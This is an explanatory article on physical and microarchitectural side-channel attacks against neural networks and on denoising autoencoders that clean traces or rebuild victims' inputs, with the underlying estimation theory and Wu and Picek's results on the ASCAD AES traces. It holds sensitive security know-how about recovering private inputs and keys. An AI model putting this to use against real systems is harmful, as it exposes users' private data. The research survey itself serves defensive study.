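# Side-channel attacks and denoising autoencoders: reconstructing neural network inputs from partial observations

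## What does a running neural network leak, and what can an attacker want from it?

A side-channel attack recovers secret data from the by-products of a computation rather than from its output. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, as do its running time and memory accesses, and someone who records these differences can sometimes work out the data. Each of these by-products is called a side channel, and a recorded sequence of measurements from one is called a trace. The method comes from cryptography. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to find the secret keys of tamper-resistant devices by measuring their power consumption. Since about 2018, researchers have also used side-channel attacks on neural networks. Some use an autoencoder, itself a neural network, to turn a poor trace into a cleaner one or into an estimate of the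 picture, sound or text that the victim's network was processing.

### The arithmetic inside a network

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a stored weight, adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, the activation function. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write the whole step as

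output = activation(Σ weight · x + bias).

Training sets a neural network's weights and biases. Inference, or running the trained network on new data, consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions that use these values.

Networks that process images usually begin with a convolution. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image, and at each position the hardware multiplies every pixel under the grid by the corresponding weight and sums the results. For a 3×3 kernel the sum is

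c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x₁ to x₉ are the nine pixels. Suppose the kernel's left column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1. Over a patch whose three rows all read 10, 10, 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570, which marks a vertical edge. Over a plain background it is 0. The next layer works on the 570, and the pixel values themselves no longer appear anywhere in the arithmetic. This is why attacks on inputs concentrate on the first layer. In VGG-19, the image classifier that Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, took as their model victim, the first convolution slides 64 kernels of this size over an image of 224×224 pixels in three colours.

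Many accelerators (chips built to run neural networks) are even easier to attack because they read the image through a line buffer, a small store for the most recent rows of pixels. In each clock cycle, one pixel enters and the circuit computes one 3×3 sum, so the power drawn in that cycle depends on only a handful of pixels. *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018), the first paper to recover an input image from a network's power traces, targeted this design for that reason. In its simulations, the convolution unit accounted for more than 80% of the line buffer's power, so the total power is a rough measure of the power used by the convolution.

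### The side channels, and who can observe them

Power consumption depends on data because transistors use energy when they switch. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) gives the standard formula for this dynamic power, P = αCV²f, where C is the electrical capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of time the transistors spend switching. The data affect α. Attackers usually approximate this effect instead of modeling each transistor, using measures such as the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the binary form of a value, or the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another. For example, the byte 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4, and overwriting it with 11011001 flips five bits.

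Measuring power traditionally takes physical access, because the attacker has to put a small resistor in the supply line and an oscilloscope across it. Wei and colleagues considered attacks by insiders, either staff of the company that hosts the hardware or members of the accelerator's design team who could implant a measuring circuit. But on some machines, software can read the processor's energy use. And on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture, one user can build a voltage sensor out of ordinary logic and detect the fluctuations caused by another user's circuit on the same chip. Etim and colleagues demonstrated this on a laboratory board, but they note that Amazon's cloud still gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, so the attack does not yet apply there.

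Electromagnetic emissions carry much the same information as power consumption, since moving charge produces a changing magnetic field, and an antenna or probe near the chip can pick them up. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, describes a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. An attacker does not always need to be that close. In cryptography, *Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi) mentions emissions from an encryption accelerator that an attacker can exploit from fifteen feet away.

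Timing is the easiest channel to observe, but it is generally coarse. It mostly reveals the network's structure, such as the number of units in a layer or the activation function. Some networks, however, skip multiplications by zero to save time, so their running time depends on the data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that predicts the victim network's classification from these timing differences.

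Anyone who can run a program on the same processor can observe the victim's cache activity. The cache is a small, fast memory that programs share, so a spy program can time its own memory accesses to tell which parts of the cache the victim has just used. An attacker who controls the operating system can also see which pages of memory the victim accesses. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) studied both kinds of trace in *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning*, where the victims were ordinary image, audio and text programs.

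For neural networks themselves the cache is less promising, because a matrix multiplication visits the same addresses in the same order whatever the picture shows. But *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular machine-learning frameworks widely use activation functions whose memory accesses depend on their input, and exploits such accesses to recover weights from programs inside SGX, Intel's hardware for shielding a program's memory. *CIPHERSTEAL*, by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, therefore goes too far in claiming that neural networks in general have fixed data flow and control flow, so that the cache shows nothing about the input.

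SGX is a trusted execution environment, hardware that encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The owner can still see the encrypted memory, which opens another channel, the pattern of memory writes. Several such environments encrypt each 16-byte block separately, based only on the key, the content and the address. The same content at the same address then always produces the same ciphertext, so a malicious operating system or hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can tell after every write whether the value changed. *TDXRay* (2026) describes how an untrusted hypervisor can also observe side effects of shared hardware, without reading any encrypted memory, while a language model processes user prompts inside TDX, a newer Intel system. Intel's threat model excludes such channels.

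### What there is to steal

Horváth and colleagues divide an attacker's targets into the network's architecture, its parameters (the weights and biases) and its inputs. The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is often a trade secret. Knowing it also helps an attacker recover the other targets, because it shows which stretch of a trace belongs to which multiplication. The weights allow someone to run a copy of the model without paying to train it. The inputs belong to someone other than the model's owner, typically a user, and may be a medical scan, a frame from a security camera or a prompt. Encryption protects them in transit and in storage, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can compute on them. Of the 27 works they catalogue, only five try to recover inputs.

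How much error an attacker can tolerate depends on the target. A cryptographic key with a few wrong bits decrypts nothing. Weights must be nearly as exact. When Horváth and colleagues added simulated errors to the weights of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, the altered weights had to correlate with the originals at above 0.9994 for accuracy to stay above 77.8%. A recovered picture can contain far more error and still be useful. Yuan and colleagues note in *CIPHERSTEAL* that losing some background pixels hardly matters if the content is still visible. An attacker may also be able to identify what a picture shows without reconstructing it. Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier on electromagnetic traces from a chip that was recognising handwritten digits, and the classifier identified the digit correctly 88.6% of the time without any information about the network's architecture or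 weights.

### A trace as a partial observation

All of these cases fit one formula,

y = g(x) + noise,

where x is the hidden input, y is the trace, and g stands for everything that the program, the chip and the measuring equipment regularly do to x on the way to the record. Chari and colleagues use the same split for keys, with an intrinsic signal that is the same on every repetition and noise that is not. Yuan and colleagues, in the work on media software, divide g further, into the program's behaviour and the attacker's limited view of that behaviour. The plus sign is a simplification. A random delay, for instance, shifts part of the trace in time and adds nothing to it, so a faithful formula would let g itself vary from run to run.

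Noise obscures information about x, while g can remove it. For example, an attacker might learn the Hamming weight of a pixel stored as one byte. The byte has 256 possible values but only nine possible weights, and 70 of those values have weight 4, so even a noiseless reading of 4 leaves 70 candidates. Memory writes reveal less, because each record shows only whether a value changed, and that value is typically a feature computed from a whole region of the image. From here on, y is called a partial observation of x, meaning a noisy or incomplete record from which x can't be read off exactly.

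Better measurement cannot restore what g has discarded, but an attacker can sometimes infer it from knowledge of what inputs usually look like, called the prior. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a denoising network can use the visible parts of an image to fill in the missing ones. This doesn't work for a well-chosen key, because its bits are independent of one another.

Attackers seldom know g in advance, and many learn it from examples. In a profiled attack, the attacker records traces for known data on a device they control or can query, learns how the data and traces are related, and uses this to infer the unknown data behind another trace. Chari and colleagues introduced the classic form, the template attack, in 2002. It requires a device that is identical to the target and that the attacker can program. For each candidate operation, the attacker collects about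 a thousand traces and computes the average signal and how the noise at different moments covaries. The attacker then assigns the unknown trace to the candidate that makes its noise most probable. Later work often replaces this statistical model with a neural network.

Profiling, in which the attacker first runs chosen images through the accelerator, helps considerably. Wei and colleagues found that an attacker who could only observe the accelerator recovered the general shape of handwritten digits, while one who could profile it first recovered more of the detail. But profiling is a demanding assumption, because two chips of the same model do not behave identically, and the attacker's practice images may not resemble what the victim processes.

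### One look or many

How much noise an attacker can remove depends on how often the secret recurs. If the noise is independent from one trace to the next, averaging n traces of the same computation divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, so a hundred traces reduce it tenfold. This works for keys and weights because they stay in the device and are used repeatedly. To recover weights, an attacker can send in thousands of known inputs and check which candidate weight best predicts the measurements. An input, however, usually passes through only once. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a security camera, where no frame is exactly like the one before.

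Chari and colleagues measured power use while RC4, an encryption algorithm, loaded its key. Single traces from two different keys looked no more different than two traces from the same key, and averaging five traces didn't help. Clear differences appeared only in averages of several dozen. Yet their template attack could classify single traces, because it used a precise model of the noise, whereas earlier methods had tried to average the noise away. The attacker still needed repeated measurements to build that model, but could take them on their own device.

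A network also uses each pixel of an image repeatedly within a single run. With a 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the border falls under nine kernel positions, so a first layer with 64 kernels uses it in 9 × 64 = 576 multiplications. These all constrain the pixel's value, and Wei and colleagues combined the power measured under different kernels to narrow it down. They are not repeated measurements of one quantity, however, because the weights and neighbouring pixels change, and hardware that runs many kernels in parallel mixes their signals.

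### Two uses of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder φ, which compresses an input x into a short internal code, and a decoder ψ, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both to make the error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² small over many examples. Since the code is usually much shorter than the input, the network cannot simply copy the input and has to learn regularities that let it rebuild typical examples. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted version x̃ but is still trained to rebuild the clean x, so the error becomes ‖x − ψ(φ(x̃))‖².

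In *Remove Some Noise*, Wu and Picek (2020) used a denoising autoencoder to clean side-channel traces, training it on pairs of noisy and clean traces from cryptographic hardware. An attacker can get the clean traces from a device whose protections they can switch off or, if that isn't possible, by averaging noisy ones. The trained network turns a noisy trace into a cleaner one. Wu and Picek state explicitly that it doesn't carry out the profiled attack, which is a separate step that looks for the key.

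The other use is to translate the trace into an estimate of the private input x. In the media-software work, Yuan and colleagues feed a cache or page-table trace to an encoder, which reduces it to 128 numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into an image, a sound or a text. This output is already the estimate of x, so no further attack follows. They call this network an autoencoder too, and its two halves are built like one, but its output is a different kind of object from its input, so only the trace cleaner is a denoising autoencoder in the strict sense. The translator is an encoder-decoder network that learns an approximate inverse of g. It trains on traces paired with the private inputs that caused them, so the attacker must already have a collection of inputs similar to the victim's.

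## How can a denoising autoencoder fill in what was not observed?

The trace cleaner and the translator both learn from pairs that match a damaged or indirect record with the right answer. A denoising autoencoder is the simplest case because its pairs are easy to make by damaging copies of clean examples. By repairing the copies, the network learns how the parts of a typical example relate to each other.

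### Training on damaged copies

In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues wanted to find good starting weights for deep networks, which were hard to train at the time. They were not trying to improve noise removal, which autoencoders had already done in work from 1987. They suspected that a useful internal code should barely change when part of the input goes missing. They reasoned that the stable structure of an image depends on many pixels at once, so a partial observation should be enough to recover it, much as people can recognise a half-hidden object.

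Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a clean example x from the training set.
2. Corrupt it at random to get x̃. Vincent and colleagues chose a fixed fraction of the components at random and set them to zero. At a fraction of one quarter, a picture of 28×28 pixels loses 196 of its 784 values.
3. Pass x̃ through the encoder φ and the decoder ψ to get a reconstruction z = ψ(φ(x̃)).
4. Measure the error between z and the clean x, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

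Over many repetitions this minimises

E[ L(x, ψ(φ(x̃))) ],

where E is the average over both the training examples and the random corruptions, and L is the loss, a measure of error. L can be the squared error ‖x − z‖². For values between 0 and 1, Vincent and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)], which punishes confident mistakes heavily.

An ordinary autoencoder with a wide enough code can reconstruct its input perfectly by copying it. Copying doesn't work for a denoising autoencoder because it reproduces the damage, so the code doesn't have to be narrower than the input. A blanked pixel has the same value as a black one, and nothing in x̃ marks which is which, so the network has to infer from the surrounding pixels whether a pixel needs repair.

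A more traditional way to handle missing values is to write down a full probability model of the data and, for each new observation, sum over all the values the missing part could have taken. Vincent and colleagues point out that this sum usually takes a lot of computation and must be redone for every example. Their network does the heavy computation during training, so each repair afterwards takes a single pass through the network, which suits an attacker with thousands of traces to process.

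### The best possible reconstruction is an average

Let y now stand for whatever the network receives, whether a blanked picture, a noisy trace or a record of memory writes, and let x be what it should return. Many different x could have produced the same y. Suppose the network answers a. Its expected squared error, given y, is

E[‖x − a‖² | y] = ‖a‖² − 2a·E[x | y] + E[‖x‖² | y].

The last term doesn't depend on a. The derivative of the other two is 2a − 2E[x | y], which is zero at a = E[x | y]. So the posterior mean, the average of all inputs consistent with the observation, weighted by their probability, has the smallest expected error. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) gives this proof and describes denoising autoencoders as a prime example of networks that learn to approximate the posterior mean from data. The cross-entropy loss gives the same result, since setting its derivative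 to zero gives zₖ = E[xₖ | y] for every pixel.

The proof does not require y to resemble x. *Implicit Density Estimation by Local Moment Matching to Sample from Auto-Encoders* (Bengio, Alain and Rifai, 2012) cites the general result that minimising squared prediction error amounts to estimating a conditional expectation. This result also applies to an encoder-decoder network that translates traces into images. An ideal network, trained with squared error on traces and the images that caused them, returns the average of all the images that could have caused a given trace.

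Real networks only approximate this average, and they have to learn the prior from a finite set of clean examples. Milanfar and Delbracio derive the best estimate for the case where no other clean examples exist. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², it is a weighted average of the stored examples u₁, u₂, …, with the weight of each uᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − uᵢ‖² / 2σ²). For example, if the stored examples are the numbers 0 and 10, the noise variance is 10 and the observation y is 4, then the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the estimate is 2.7. An attacker's network that fitted its training images perfectly in this sense could only return blends of those images. To reconstruct a new image, it has to learn something more general than the training set.

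### Three small examples

Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and let y = x + noise, where the noise is independent of x and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of x is then proportional to y, so only the factor is unknown. An estimate a·y has error variance 4(a − 1)² + a², which is smallest at a = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, where it equals 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The best estimate is therefore 0.8y. Using y itself as the estimate would give an error variance of 1, so shrinking each reading by a fifth reduces the error variance by a fifth. The gain comes entirely from the prior, because a large reading is more often a large x with noise that moved it away from zero than an even larger x with noise that moved it towards zero.

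Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The attacker sees x₁ exactly and x₂ not at all. The best estimate of x₂ is 0.9x₁, with error variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Without x₁, the best estimate would be 0, with error variance 1, so seeing one neighbour reduces the error variance by 81%. The 2008 network fills in its blanks in the same way, but it uses hundreds of neighbours and relations more complicated than a correlation. If the correlation were 0, as it is between the bits of a well-chosen key, x₁ would not help to estimate x₂.

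Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like a coin toss, and the trace contains no information about it. The posterior mean is 0, which is the best answer under squared error even though x is never 0. Answering 0 always gives a squared error of 1, while answering +1 gives 0 half the time and (−1 − 1)² = 4 the other half, an average of 2.

Reconstructions look blurred because the network averages the images that could have produced the trace. If the trace is consistent with an edge at either of two adjacent pixel columns, the network returns a grey strip between them that appears in neither plausible image. Milanfar and Delbracio describe the same effect in photographs, where averaging all plausible clean images loses detail, especially when there is a lot of noise. Blur can therefore show where the plausible images differ. But a network that is too small or badly trained also produces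 blur, so blur alone is not a reliable measure of the attacker's uncertainty.

### The correction as a slope

When the noise is Gaussian and simply adds to the signal, the posterior mean can be written in another form, known as Tweedie's formula:

x̂(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y).

Here x̂(y) is the best estimate, σ² is the noise variance, and p(y) is the probability density of the noisy observations, which is the prior blurred by the noise. The gradient ∇ log p(y), often called the score, points in the direction in which p(y) increases fastest. The best correction therefore moves y in that direction, towards more probable observations.

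Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, prove it in a few lines. Start from p(y) = ∫ g(y − x) p(x) dx, where g is the Gaussian density of the noise. Differentiating g with respect to y brings down a factor (x − y)/σ², so

σ² ∇p(y) = ∫ (x − y) p(x, y) dx.

Dividing both sides by p(y) gives the formula, because the left side becomes σ² ∇ log p(y) and the right side becomes the average of x − y given y, which is x̂(y) − y.

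In the noisy number example, the observations have variance 4 + 1 = 5, so log p(y) is −y²/10 plus a constant, and its slope is −y/5. Multiplying this slope by σ² = 1 and adding it to y gives 0.8y, the same answer as before.

Suppose the trace does carry information about the coin toss, so that each observation y is the true value x, either −1 or +1, plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. The observations cluster around −1 and +1, and their density has a local minimum at 0. The posterior mean of x is tanh(4y), so an observation of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.38, which is closer to +1. At y = 0, the slope of the density is zero and the estimate stays at 0, even though x is never 0. A correction of zero therefore does not prove that a reconstruction is plausible. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review, notes more generally that the gradient can vanish at low points of the density as well as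 at its peaks.

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) credits Pascal Vincent's 2011 work with the first formal account of the link between denoising and the gradient of the log density, for one family of denoising autoencoders. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) then extended the result to networks of any form. They showed that a denoising autoencoder trained with squared error and weak Gaussian noise, given enough capacity and examples, learns corrections proportional to the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the density of the clean data. Their result holds only in the limit as the noise goes to zero. Tweedie's formula is exact at every noise level, but it uses the gradient of the log density after the noise has blurred it.

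A denoising autoencoder is trained only to repair damaged examples, but its corrections show which way probability increases from any point. This is rather surprising, because training does not involve an explicit probability density, and nobody knows how to write one down for photographs. One can use these corrections for tasks the network was never trained to do.

Tweedie's formula assumes additive Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply as it stands to side-channel traces with blanked pixels or random delays. The posterior-mean result still applies because it holds for any type of corruption.

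### From a correction to a whole picture

Diffusion models, which generate images, take many such steps in a row. In Milanfar and Delbracio's account, developers gradually add noise to training images until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse the process one stage at a time. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and run the stages backwards. The equation for this reverse process includes the gradient of the log density at each noise level, which can be calculated from a denoiser's output with Tweedie's formula. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) calls this the core relationship underlying diffusion models.

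Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli built a version from a single denoiser that does not need the noise level as an input. They start with random pixels, apply a small fraction of the denoiser's correction, add a little fresh noise to avoid getting stuck, and repeat as the total noise shrinks. Without the fresh noise, the process typically converged in fewer than 40 steps. The results had sharp contours, shading and sometimes detailed texture.

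The same procedure can fill gaps when some pixels, or some weighted sums of pixels, are known exactly. At each step, the algorithm moves those quantities towards their known values and uses the denoiser's correction to adjust everything else. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli applied it to several kinds of missing data without retraining the denoiser. When they removed a solid block of 30×30 pixels, each random start produced a different filling, and every one looked plausible and matched its surroundings. When they kept a random 10% of the pixels across the image, the restored pictures were very similar to the originals. This fits the hidden-pixel example, because every gap between scattered pixels is close to a known pixel, while the middle of a large block is far from any.

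If an unobserved value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, we can report the average, 0, or pick +1 or −1 at random. The random pick always looks like a real input, but its average squared error is 2, compared with 1 for reporting 0. In general, a random draw from the posterior has, on average, twice the squared error of the posterior mean.

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli found this trade-off when they restored images whose resolution they had reduced by averaging 4×4 blocks of pixels. They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold smaller squared error. On a standard set of five images, single restorations scored 29.47 decibels. Averages of ten restorations scored 31.20 decibels, about a third less squared error, but were visibly blurrier.

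They conclude that comparing the result with the original isn't very meaningful when the measurements are sparse, because the algorithm then relies on the prior to "hallucinate" what is missing. In their view, people should judge whether the result looks natural. That standard is reasonable for repairing photographs but wrong for an attack, which aims to recover the victim's actual input. Replacing a blurred average with a sharp sample makes the picture more convincing but increases its squared error. Comparing many samples would be more useful than relying on any single one, because the details that stay the same across samples are those determined by the trace and the prior together.

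### What no denoiser can add

Information theory sets a limit on all of these methods. The mutual information I(x; y) measures, in bits, how much an observation y reduces the uncertainty about x. Suppose someone computes an estimate x̂ from y alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; y).

Processing the trace y cannot increase the information it contains about this particular input x, as long as the reconstruction x̂ depends on x only through y. This is true regardless of how large the network is, how many other images it was trained on, or whether the procedure adds random noise.

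In the hidden-pixel example, the estimate 0.9x₁ is accurate, but it depends only on x₁, so two victims whose images share x₁ and differ in x₂ get identical reconstructions. The prior supplies what is generally true of neighbouring pixels. No network, however good, can recover how this particular x₂ differs from its expected value, which is the source of the remaining variance of 0.19. Likewise, if all values of a byte are equally likely, a Hamming weight of 4 leaves 70 candidates, so it supplies only log₂(256/70), or about 1.9, of the 8 bits. No decoder can recover the other 6.1 bits from that reading.

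An attacker who knows the prior can still guess very accurately. If 90% of all inputs are +1, always answering +1 is right 90% of the time without measuring anything. High accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of a leak, and separating leaked detail from invented detail requires special tests.

The inequality implies that cleaning a trace adds no information, so there seems to be no reason to clean it before attacking it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study the same puzzle for image classifiers, which people often run on denoised pictures. They first prove, for two classes, that an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities, never does better on processed data than on the original. They then study a classifier that learns from examples. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the classifier estimates the centre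 of each cloud from N training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. As N grows, it approaches the ideal classifier.

Turgeman and Tirer show that a suitable reduction in the number of dimensions lowers a classifier's error for any finite, nonzero number of training examples, split equally between two classes. Their result relies on formulas that become accurate when there are many dimensions. The reduction keeps the difference between the two class centres and removes directions that contain only noise. Without it, the classifier must estimate the centres in those directions too, and its small errors there add up. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 cut the error rate by about 6% in relative terms when the classes overlapped strongly, and by about 5% when they lay further apart. The benefit vanishes when there are no training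 examples, because the classifier can only guess, and as the number of examples goes to infinity.

They found the same rise and fall with real networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding noise to both training and test images. Their denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean, unlabelled pictures that the classifier never received. Because of this outside knowledge, the classifier needs fewer examples to learn from denoised pictures, even though each contains no more information about its class than the noisy version. Denoising can therefore help without violating the inequality. A trace cleaner should likewise help a side-channel attacker most when the attacker has a moderate number of profiling traces, and its advantage should shrink as that number grows.

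### When the practice damage is not the real damage

Everything so far assumes that y arises in the attack as it did in training. An attacker who trains on one device and measures another can't count on this. The first example shows what goes wrong when only the noise level changes. Someone trains for noise of variance 1 and so uses 0.8y, while the true noise variance is something else:

| True noise variance | Error of the raw reading | Error of 0.8y | Smallest possible error |
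|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.72 | 2.00 |

The denoiser still helps when there is more noise than expected, but it corrects too little. If the noise is much weaker than expected, with a variance below about 0.44, the attacker would do better to use the raw reading, because the denoiser shrinks real signal as if it were noise.

Deep networks can fail more abruptly than this. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues found in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) that the leading image denoisers of the time overfitted to the noise levels in their training set and did very poorly at new ones. The biases, the constants that each layer adds, caused much of this failure. When the researchers removed them, networks trained on a narrow range of noise levels performed well over a broad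 one.

A denoising network without additive constants can handle unfamiliar noise levels because, with the usual activation functions, doubling its input doubles its output. An image with twice the usual noise is the same as a half-contrast image with the usual noise, multiplied by two. The network can therefore treat an unfamiliar amount of noise as a familiar amount on a fainter image. For example, the denoiser in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) was trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to about 64 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. It reached 28.9 decibels at a noise level of 65, 22.8 at 150 and 20.0 at 200, with no sudden collapse. Twenty decibels correspond to a typical pixel error of about 25 brightness levels, which is large but far below the noise level of 200.

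A change in the kind of noise is harder to handle. According to *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching* (2025), denoisers trained on artificial Gaussian noise fail on real camera noise, and those trained on real noise struggle with artificial noise. Real camera noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so a network trained on independent noise may preserve it as texture. *IDF* (2025) attributes part of the problem to network size, because high-capacity networks can fit the particular noise patterns they train on. *Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026) lists the usual symptoms as oversmoothing, lost detail and visible artifacts. Artifacts are the most troublesome in a side-channel attack, because the attacker has no clean original to compare them with.

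One remedy is to train on a wide range of corruptions. Another, used in *Transforming Noise Distributions with Histogram Matching*, is to change the noise in the new data until it resembles the training noise. Both require some idea of what the real noise is like, because a denoiser trained only on added noise does not learn to undo a random delay.

The prior can be wrong too. In the coin toss with an uninformative trace, suppose the attacker's practice data were 90% +1 but the victim's inputs are evenly split. The attacker's estimate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its average squared error is 1.64 instead of 1. The extra 0.64 is the square of the distance between the wrong estimate, 0.8, and the right one, 0. Under squared error, the average extra error always equals the average squared distance between the two estimates, so a wrong prior can never reduce the expected error. *Mutual Information,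 Relative Entropy and Estimation Error in Semi-martingale Channels* (2017) proves that the extra error is never negative for a much wider class of signals, and uses it to measure how far apart the assumed and true distributions are.

Even the general shape of the prior matters. For an input assumed to be Gaussian with variance 1, *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) gives the estimate y/(1 + σ²), where y is the reading and σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is 1, a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5. But if the input can only be 1 or −1, a value of 1.5 is impossible, and the correct prior would have given 0.995.

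More data can make up for some of this, but only if the attacker's prior gives the true input a nonzero probability. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) equates the accumulated extra loss from a wrong prior with the relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the true observations and those the assumed model predicts. The theorem requires that the assumed prior not rule out any input that can occur. This matters because the posterior mean weights each candidate by its prior probability times how well it explains the trace, so a candidate with zero prior probability gets zero weight, however clean the trace.

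## How well do denoising autoencoders clean side-channel measurements?

Most of the evidence on trace cleaners comes from attacks on encryption, where success is easy to measure because the attacker either finds the key or does not. The central study is Wu and Picek (2020). *Diffuse Some Noise* (Karayalçin, Perin and Picek, 2025) credits an earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, who trained a denoising autoencoder on averaged traces, though Wu and Picek believed that nobody had used one on side-channel traces before. Wu and Picek extended the idea to hiding defences, which obscure leakage with noise or random timing, by treating each defence as a kind of noise to remove.

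### How the experiments worked

Wu and Picek assume an attacker who can switch off the protections on one device, records the training pairs there, and then cleans traces from a second device whose protections stay on. This is realistic in some settings. Certification laboratories commonly switch protections off, and a chip may protect the creation of digital signatures but not their verification, although both use much the same arithmetic.

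Wu and Picek used ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic traces from a chip running the encryption standard AES. The main version has 60,000 traces under one fixed key, each with 700 measurements from around the moment when the chip processes one byte of that key. Wu and Picek used the original recordings as the clean traces and added noise in software to make the noisy copies. Every noisy trace therefore had a perfectly matching clean one, and the experiments did not test the attack on differences between two chips.

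The encoder has 14 convolutional blocks followed by a middle layer of 512 units, and the decoder mirrors the encoder. A shallower network could realign shifted traces but failed on the other kinds of noise. Wu and Picek warn that the middle layer loses signal if it is too small and lets irrelevant detail through if it is too large. Their 512-unit layer is only a mild constraint, since a linear projection from 700 dimensions to 512 would keep 73% of the variance of purely random noise. Most of the cleaning probably comes from training on pairs of noisy and clean traces. Wu and Picek used 10,000 pairs, and training took less than an hour on average.

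They simulated six kinds of noise or defence:

- Gaussian noise and uniform noise change the height of every measurement at random.
- Misalignment shifts the whole trace by up to 50 points.
- Random delays insert extra points in many places.
- Clock jitter inserts or deletes up to four points at each step.
- Shuffling replaces the segment for the attacked byte with a segment from a randomly chosen one of the 16 bytes that AES processes in a round. Wu and Picek concede that this may not have quite the same effect as real shuffling.

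A template attack, a simple neural network and a convolutional network then each ranked the 256 candidates for the key byte, using up to 10,000 traces. The score for each attack was its guessing entropy, the average rank of the correct byte over 100 random orderings of the traces. An attack succeeds when this average reaches 0, the top rank.

### What cleaning achieved

The table shows how many traces the convolutional attacker needed.

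| Change to the traces | No cleaning | Standard remedy | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 831 | – | 751 |
| Misalignment | 9,627 | 1,180 (static alignment) | 822 |
| Random delays | over 10,000 | over 10,000 (frequency analysis) | 1,322 |
| Clock jitter | over 10,000 | over 10,000 (frequency analysis) | 8,045 |
| Shuffling | over 10,000 | over 10,000 (10,000 more profiling traces) | 7,754 |
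| Gaussian noise | over 10,000 | 1,754 averages of ten traces | 8,751 |

Static alignment shifts each trace until a distinctive pattern lines up. Frequency analysis measures how much power the trace has at each frequency and ignores exact timing.

What each change destroys may explain the differences between the rows. Misalignment moves the measurements but removes few of them, and after cleaning the attacker did as well as on the original data. The simulated delays only insert points, and each delay leaves a small spike, as real delay instructions do, which the network can use as a marker. Clock jitter deletes measurements, and shuffling usually swaps out the segment that depends on the attacked byte. A denoiser can't restore information that a trace no longer contains, and in both cases the attacker needed more than nine times as many traces as on the original data, even after cleaning.

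The test on the original data had no added noise, and the autoencoder learned to reproduce its own input through the middle layer. Even so, cleaning reduced the number of traces the simple neural network needed from 1,930 to 1,084, and the number the template attack needed from 5,928 to 4,667. The exception was a template attack that first reduced each trace to its 20 principal components, the combinations of measurements that vary most. It needed 615 traces before cleaning and 635 after. This fits Turgeman and Tirer's explanation of how processing can help without adding information. A simpler trace helps an attacker that struggles with 700 noisy measurements, but not one that has already simplified the trace itself.

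When Wu and Picek combined five of the changes, leaving out uniform noise, no attacker found the key. After cleaning, the convolutional attacker still ranked the correct byte 27th on average. On a version of ASCAD with random keys in the profiling traces, the correct byte's average rank was 28 with the autoencoder and 56 with frequency analysis.

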